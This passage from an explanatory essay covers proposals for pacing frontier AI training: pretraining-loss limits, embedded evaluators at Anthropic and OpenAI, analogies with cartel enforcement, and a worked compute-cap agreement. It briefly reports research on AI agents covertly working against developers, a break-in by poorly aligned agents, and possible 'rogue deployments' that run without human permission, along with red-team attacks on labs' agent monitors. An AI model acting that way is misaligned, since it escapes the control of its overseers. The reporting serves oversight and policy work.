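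They would also have taken a long time to find out. METR published its estimate about 13 months after the speed-up began, and several models have to appear before anyone can tell a faster trend from one unusually good model.

Simpler measures of research speed also have problems. In May, METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The amount of code a lab writes can also mislead, because if coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

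### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Labs train a model in two main stages. It first learns to predict text (pretraining), then attempts tasks while the training process rewards good results (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model, after the first stage, predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave a probability p to the token (a word or part of one) that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 47% it would be 0.76.

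On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

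Pachocki proposed that labs set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This proposal is much closer to a quota than anything the lab leaders said in September.

METR calculated the trend from OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

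The second line covers less than a year, so it may not be a lasting trend. Another LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, part of the drop is a one-time effect.

OpenAI's progress didn't speed up in the same way on broad capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. So whether OpenAI sped up depends on which of two reasonable measures is used.

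Loss still has advantages as a basis for a limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many tests have become too easy. It also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a cap on compute misses. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute for that reason.

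But labs would first have to agree on how to calculate average loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. The labs would also need to test on the same text, which none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its rivals its private code for this purpose.

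A bigger problem is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab at the limit could therefore keep improving its models by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. The electrode maker Showa Denko did something similar when it kept to the agreed price but offered a better product.

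Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries about labs relying more on reinforcement learning, which is hard to make safe, and using the wait to find better ways to train. A lab that found them could make a much larger jump once it was allowed to cross the limit.

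Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The largest sugar refiner refused to share its sales figures for a similar reason. Labs could avoid most of this disclosure if an outsider measured a model's loss and told the other labs only whether it had crossed the limit. The outsider would still need to know that the lab had handed over its best model.

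## Outside evaluators inside AI labs in 2026

An embedded evaluator is more likely to find out whether a lab has handed over its best model than someone who only tests the model from outside. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators in.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued against relying on such late tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught it.

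### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

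METR had weaker rights under its earlier terms, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but outsiders can't judge how a company uses a veto, because they never see the reviews it blocks.

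METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was done on terms that were better for readers. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew that a lot of evidence was missing, even though they couldn't see it.

Anthropic says an evaluator should know how tests of AI models go wrong, own no shares in the company it evaluates, and not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial criteria. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it takes no payment for its assessments. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a lot of free tokens, meaning labs let it run their models without charge.

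Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards, and attack them to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Anthropic also wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

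Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. In October the company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table's summary of their work draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

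| Assessor | What it studies | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with training, testing and monitoring records |
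| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests and many transcripts |

The assessors have different amounts of freedom. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

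Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo and Transluce will both publish reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

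Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction, since it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. Results about a model like the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face break-in would therefore reach the committee but not the public.

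### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. It is less clear how far each has gone towards letting one work inside the company.

Google and Meta had already taken part in a joint exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

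METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such a deployment hard to stop. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

SpaceXAI did not take part. But METR lists xAI, as the company was then called, among those that have given it access and free tokens for assessments.

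### How independent are the evaluators?

The blogger SE Gyges attacked Anthropic's choice of METR in September, a month before the company announced METR's new access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with ties like these would probably have to turn down the audit.

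Gyges also traces a financial link between METR and investors in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits having no proof. METR's other funding makes this link less worrying. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences.

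METR's small size is harder to dismiss. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people METR has at Anthropic are already about a sixth of its staff, and it has promised work at OpenAI too. Accenture could provide many more people, but it charges for them. It also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

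Gyges's last objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they don't "play nice". METR has acknowledged a milder version of this, writing that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise with the four labs. Any of them could have dropped out without METR disclosing it publicly. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

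METR has still contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR disagreed with the company again in November, about the early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from another organisation. They found new weaknesses at both companies and published summaries.

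The labs have tolerated some embarrassment, but these cases don't show how a lab would react to a finding that could stop a major release. By early December, METR had been at Anthropic on the new terms for about seven weeks, and Transluce was just starting at OpenAI. The labs also invited the evaluators while politicians and the press were paying close attention, and might become less accommodating once that attention fades.

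Critics mainly complain that OpenAI offered less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of the pledge. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which are less than Altman promised. The evaluators say the pilots are only a beginning. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Apollo treats its right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

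### Checking claims or gathering evidence

Before Apollo Research signed with OpenAI, it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that a developer make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then report the results publicly. Apollo warned that the effort might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the labs gave their findings little weight in their decisions.

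Apollo's pilot follows this design. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. A single clear incident could disprove the claim about internal use, but finding none would leave some doubt, as it does when a cartel checks whether a member is making secret sales.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that most of the labs' claims are ready for this kind of test. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view. She thinks the companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers don't yet have settled ways to measure the risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists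 could then judge the evaluators as well as the labs, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

The two approaches suit different agreements. If labs promised to stay within a numerical limit, an evaluator could check that claim. If they promised only to manage risks responsibly, outsiders would need the evidence itself to judge whether a lab had kept its word. Anthropic's redactions show that this evidence may be hard to get. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

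### Who would tell a rival?

In the joint exercise in early 2026, METR held private information from four competing companies at once, much as a cartel's intermediary does. But METR wrote a separate private report for each company, and its public report included only the private information that the companies had approved for release. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. These limits were a sensible way to persuade rivals to take part, but a lab in a mutual agreement would need those comparisons to know who had broken it.

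The table sets two of the new arrangements beside the two intermediaries that kept cartels' books.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | AC-Treuhand | Sugar Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee but uses free tokens | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The producers | The refiners |
| Who chooses the questions | Anthropic defined the role; METR does its own risk assessments | The two agreed on a scope | The producers | The refiners, often by accusing one another |
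| Access to original records | Employee-like | Selected material; OpenAI decides on further requests | Audited the producers' figures | Only with a refiner's permission |
| Right to publish | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, but only about released models | None; the work was secret | Circulated data to members, mostly as totals |
| Reporting a breach to rivals | Through public reports | Through public reports | Yes, as part of its job | Yes, at members' meetings |
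| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access, according to Gyges | After six weeks | The cartel ended when producers couldn't agree on shares | A refiner could refuse further audits |

The cartels' intermediaries worked for all the members jointly, and their job included telling members about each other's conduct. AI evaluators have a separate agreement with each lab they examine, and none is known to tell one lab privately whether another is keeping its promises.

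Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.70 until both had better monitoring, and OpenAI secretly trained one at 0.68. An evaluator working at OpenAI under Transluce's terms might see the model but couldn't publish about it while OpenAI kept it internal. The evaluator could tell the board's committee, but Anthropic would have to learn of the breach from someone else. If OpenAI kept the model internal for eight months, the detection lag could be at least that long, compared with about six weeks in the lysine cartel.

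METR's rights at Anthropic would probably work better in such a case. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in November, so on similar terms it might be able to announce that Anthropic had crossed the limit. Rivals would then have to decide, without seeing the figures, whether to trust METR's judgment.

According to Cotra, the labs learn about one another's safety work mostly from published papers and reports, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Public reports rarely include enough detail for another lab to copy what works. Cotra adds that people have tried to set up private sharing of evidence between labs and found it very difficult.

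METR is the obvious candidate for the kind of shared auditor Felstead described, since it already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It would presumably need each company's permission to share what it learned there with the other.

The labs do have one working channel for a narrower purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the first three were using it to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. They wanted to detect Chinese competitors that were distilling the labs' models in breach of the labs' terms of service.

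The forum shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information through a body they run together when they all benefit. But the labs were looking for outsiders who tried to copy their models, and a lab that reports an attempt reveals little about its own research. Under a pacing agreement, each lab would have to supply evidence that could show it had broken the rules.

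## What a workable agreement between labs would need

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said the labs should negotiate the framework together and outsiders should be able to verify it, but it didn't suggest any terms. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to do it.

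The example below gives some terms of an agreement between four invented labs, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, on the assumption that Congress has authorised it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a bill that would protect legitimate joint work on AI security risks, and Congress might authorise the agreement by widening that bill.

### The cap and the quarterly report

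The labs agree not to train any model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The count covers every stage of training, including the training of any earlier model that the new one started from, so a lab can't split one large run into several small ones. Every quarter, each lab reports the size of its largest run to a shared verifier.

That figure would prove little by itself, so each lab also accounts for the time of all its chips. Suppose Birch has 500,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, which gives it about 1,100 million chip-hours a quarter. If the chips train at 40% of full speed, a run at the cap takes about 350 million. Birch submits this ledger:

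| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (4.3 × 10²⁶ operations) | 300 | Reruns random parts of the training |
| Smaller runs and experiments | 250 | Job records and samples of code |
| Running models for customers | 450 | Network traffic and billing totals |
| Repairs and idle time | 70 | Power meters and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 30 | Asks Birch for an explanation |

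On 200,000 chips, a run at the cap takes about ten weeks, so a forbidden run could finish before the quarterly report arrived. The verifier therefore needs to see the ledger as Birch fills it in. The verifier tells the other labs only whether Birch stayed within the cap, not how many hours it spent on customers. Those hours would show roughly how much Birch was selling, which is the kind of information the lysine producers exchanged to run their cartel.

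Labs could agree on how to divide their computing instead of limiting training runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government require labs to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety work. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because a lab that passed off other research as safety work would have to share it with its rivals. Birch uses only 41% of its computing for customers, so it would have to move another 320 million chip-hours to them.

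Lifland and colleagues concede that such limits are imperfect proxies for risk. A cap on training is also an imperfect proxy, and it becomes less useful as methods improve. The four labs' agreement therefore lasts one year, and they must set a new cap to renew it.

### When the numbers don't quite add up

Birch's 30 million unexplained chip-hours may just reflect poor records, but they would also be enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ operations of secret training. Birch has 30 days to explain them, and any hours it can't explain count towards its largest run. If it can't explain any of them, that run would total about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still under the cap, but a second gap of the same size would push it over. This rule gives Birch a good reason to keep better records, and nobody has to decide whether Birch lied.

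A mild response also protects the agreement from false alarms. Suppose an honest lab fails a quarterly check 5% of the time. Four honest labs would go through 16 checks a year and have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm ended the agreement, it would probably collapse within a year even if nobody cheated.

### How likely the verifier must be to catch a cheat

Under the earlier condition for random detection, complying is worthwhile only if the verifier is likely enough to detect a violation. The table gives the lowest sufficient chance of detection per quarter, assuming a quarterly discount factor of 0.9.

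| Value of undetected defection | No risk of a lasting lead | 10% chance each quarter that a lasting lead ends the game |
|---|---|---|
| Four times cooperation | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Twice cooperation | 0.11 | 0.23 |

These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a real lab would gain by defecting. The last column also assumes that once someone gains a lasting lead, neither honest labs nor cheats have anything more to gain. If cheating made a lab more likely to win that lead itself, the verifier would have to be even better at catching cheats.

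Several imperfect checks together can work fairly well. Suppose that in any quarter the ledger has a 50% chance of exposing a forbidden run, whistleblowers have a 20% chance and staff interviews have a 15% chance. If these chances are independent, at least one check catches the run 66% of the time. That is enough for every case in the table except the hardest. But a well-organised cheat could probably defeat several checks at once, so the real figure would be lower.

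Making defection less valuable, for example through a waiting period, may be easier than improving detection that much. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If all four labs waited 90 days, the verifier would have about three months to find a forbidden model before it could help build the next one. A lab that had hidden the model could ignore the wait, but it would have to hide the research too.

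### Responding to a proven breach

A lab breaches the agreement if it trains above the cap, falsifies records or refuses to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can likewise presume a violation when a country won't cooperate. The verifier establishes the facts, and a separate panel with no lab employees decides the penalty.

Suppose the verifier proves that Cedar used 7 × 10²⁶ operations, 2 × 10²⁶ over the cap. A cartel would traditionally respond by going back to competing. When a cartel starts a price war, its members lose money but customers pay less. If the labs start racing again, they have to pay for larger runs, and the public faces the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce.

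Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months, AI agents as poorly aligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in might be able to take over the entire internet. A lab leader who believes that has a strong reason to forgive Cedar rather than race, and Cedar may count on that. The threat to race is therefore least convincing from the labs that take the danger most seriously. Those labs might race anyway for fear of falling behind, but Cedar couldn't be sure they would.

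A milder option is to relax the cap temporarily, so that the other three could each train one model with up to 7 × 10²⁶ operations before the old limit returned. This would remove much of Cedar's advantage, but it would barely punish Cedar and would add three more oversized models.

The panel could instead subtract the excess from Cedar's limit for its next run, leaving it 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But Cedar could keep putting off the cut, as OPEC's overproducers did. Cedar should therefore have to stop using the forbidden model at once and lose twice the excess, which would leave it 1 × 10²⁶ operations for the next run.

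The others could also exclude Cedar from shared benefits, such as joint testing or a vote on the next cap. But they should keep warning it about cyberattacks and dangerous model behaviour, because cutting off the lab with the most powerful model from these warnings would put everyone at risk.

The other labs could publicize a violation with almost no harm to themselves. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in those practices after losing candidates over them. If he is right, a lab caught cheating might struggle to recruit. But he has an interest in saying this, and some researchers would be happy to work for whichever lab has the best model.

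The labs could also require deposits, because a court can enforce a lawful contract. Each lab would pay in advance and lose its deposit after a proven breach. In the hardest case in the table, a deposit worth about five times a lab's gain from a quarter of compliance would lower the required chance of detection from 0.70 to about 0.33. Forfeited deposits could go to safety research, so that rivals wouldn't profit from false accusations.

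The panel would announce Cedar's breach, take its deposit, order it to shelve the model, and cut its next training run. The other labs could exceed the cap only if Cedar refused to comply.

### The rule for leaving

Any lab may leave the agreement after three months' notice, during which the cap and the inspections still apply. Without a notice period, a lab could buy more chips, prepare its data and quit the day before it started a forbidden run.

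The members may also vote to suspend the cap if a developer outside the agreement trains a model above it. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A year of restraint could use up much of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

### Where the comparison with cartels helps and where it fails

Unlike the lysine producers, the four labs could write down exact terms, invite inspectors and ask the government to back the penalties. An employee with a troubled conscience is a threat to a cartel, but lab employees who believe in a slowdown might help enforce the agreement by exposing breaches. The support for the July statement suggests that such employees exist. Leniency could also help, if a lab that reported its own breach kept part of its deposit.

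Some labs may value restraint for its own sake. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reports. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the formula, a lab that values safety gains more from cooperation, so an agreement can work with a less reliable verifier.

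It is hard to tell how much the labs are willing to give up. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced these steps, so investors evidently didn't expect them to be ruinous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

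The comparison with cartels is weakest on what the members produce and how much harm one breach can do. The lysine cartel could measure output in tonnes, but a cap on computing operations limits capability only roughly. The cartel also survived years of false reports from Cheil, because each hidden tonne did little damage. A forbidden model could give a lab a lasting lead, and labs have no equivalent of the cartel's compensation sales to undo it.

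### When safety machinery restrains ordinary competition

Arrangements that help labs limit dangerous training could also help them overcharge customers. Felstead describes how safety cooperation might become collusion. Two labs might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, supposedly to pay for safety research. One might leave business customers to the other and concentrate on consumers. Staff who test a rival's unreleased model might learn when it will go on sale.

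A cap can also protect whoever is ahead when it begins, because a weaker lab can't catch up by training a larger model. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The EU's top antitrust official sees competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. One expert questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce worried that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, companies will ask for the same treatment for other social goals.

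Felstead discusses time limits and outside review for pauses, as well as a draft law from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt the sharing of information about frontier AI risks from antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large-scale computing, so it would not affect small companies.

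In the example, the labs could discuss the cap, the records and any breach, but only with a government official in the room. They could not discuss prices, customers or release dates.

Prices would provide another check. A cap on training frees chips that labs can use to serve customers, so it shouldn't make today's models more expensive. If all four labs raised their prices soon after the cap began, the authorities would have good reason to investigate. Reserving a minimum share of chips for customers, as Lifland and colleagues propose, might be safer still, because it would push labs to supply more, whereas a cartel's quota makes its members supply less.
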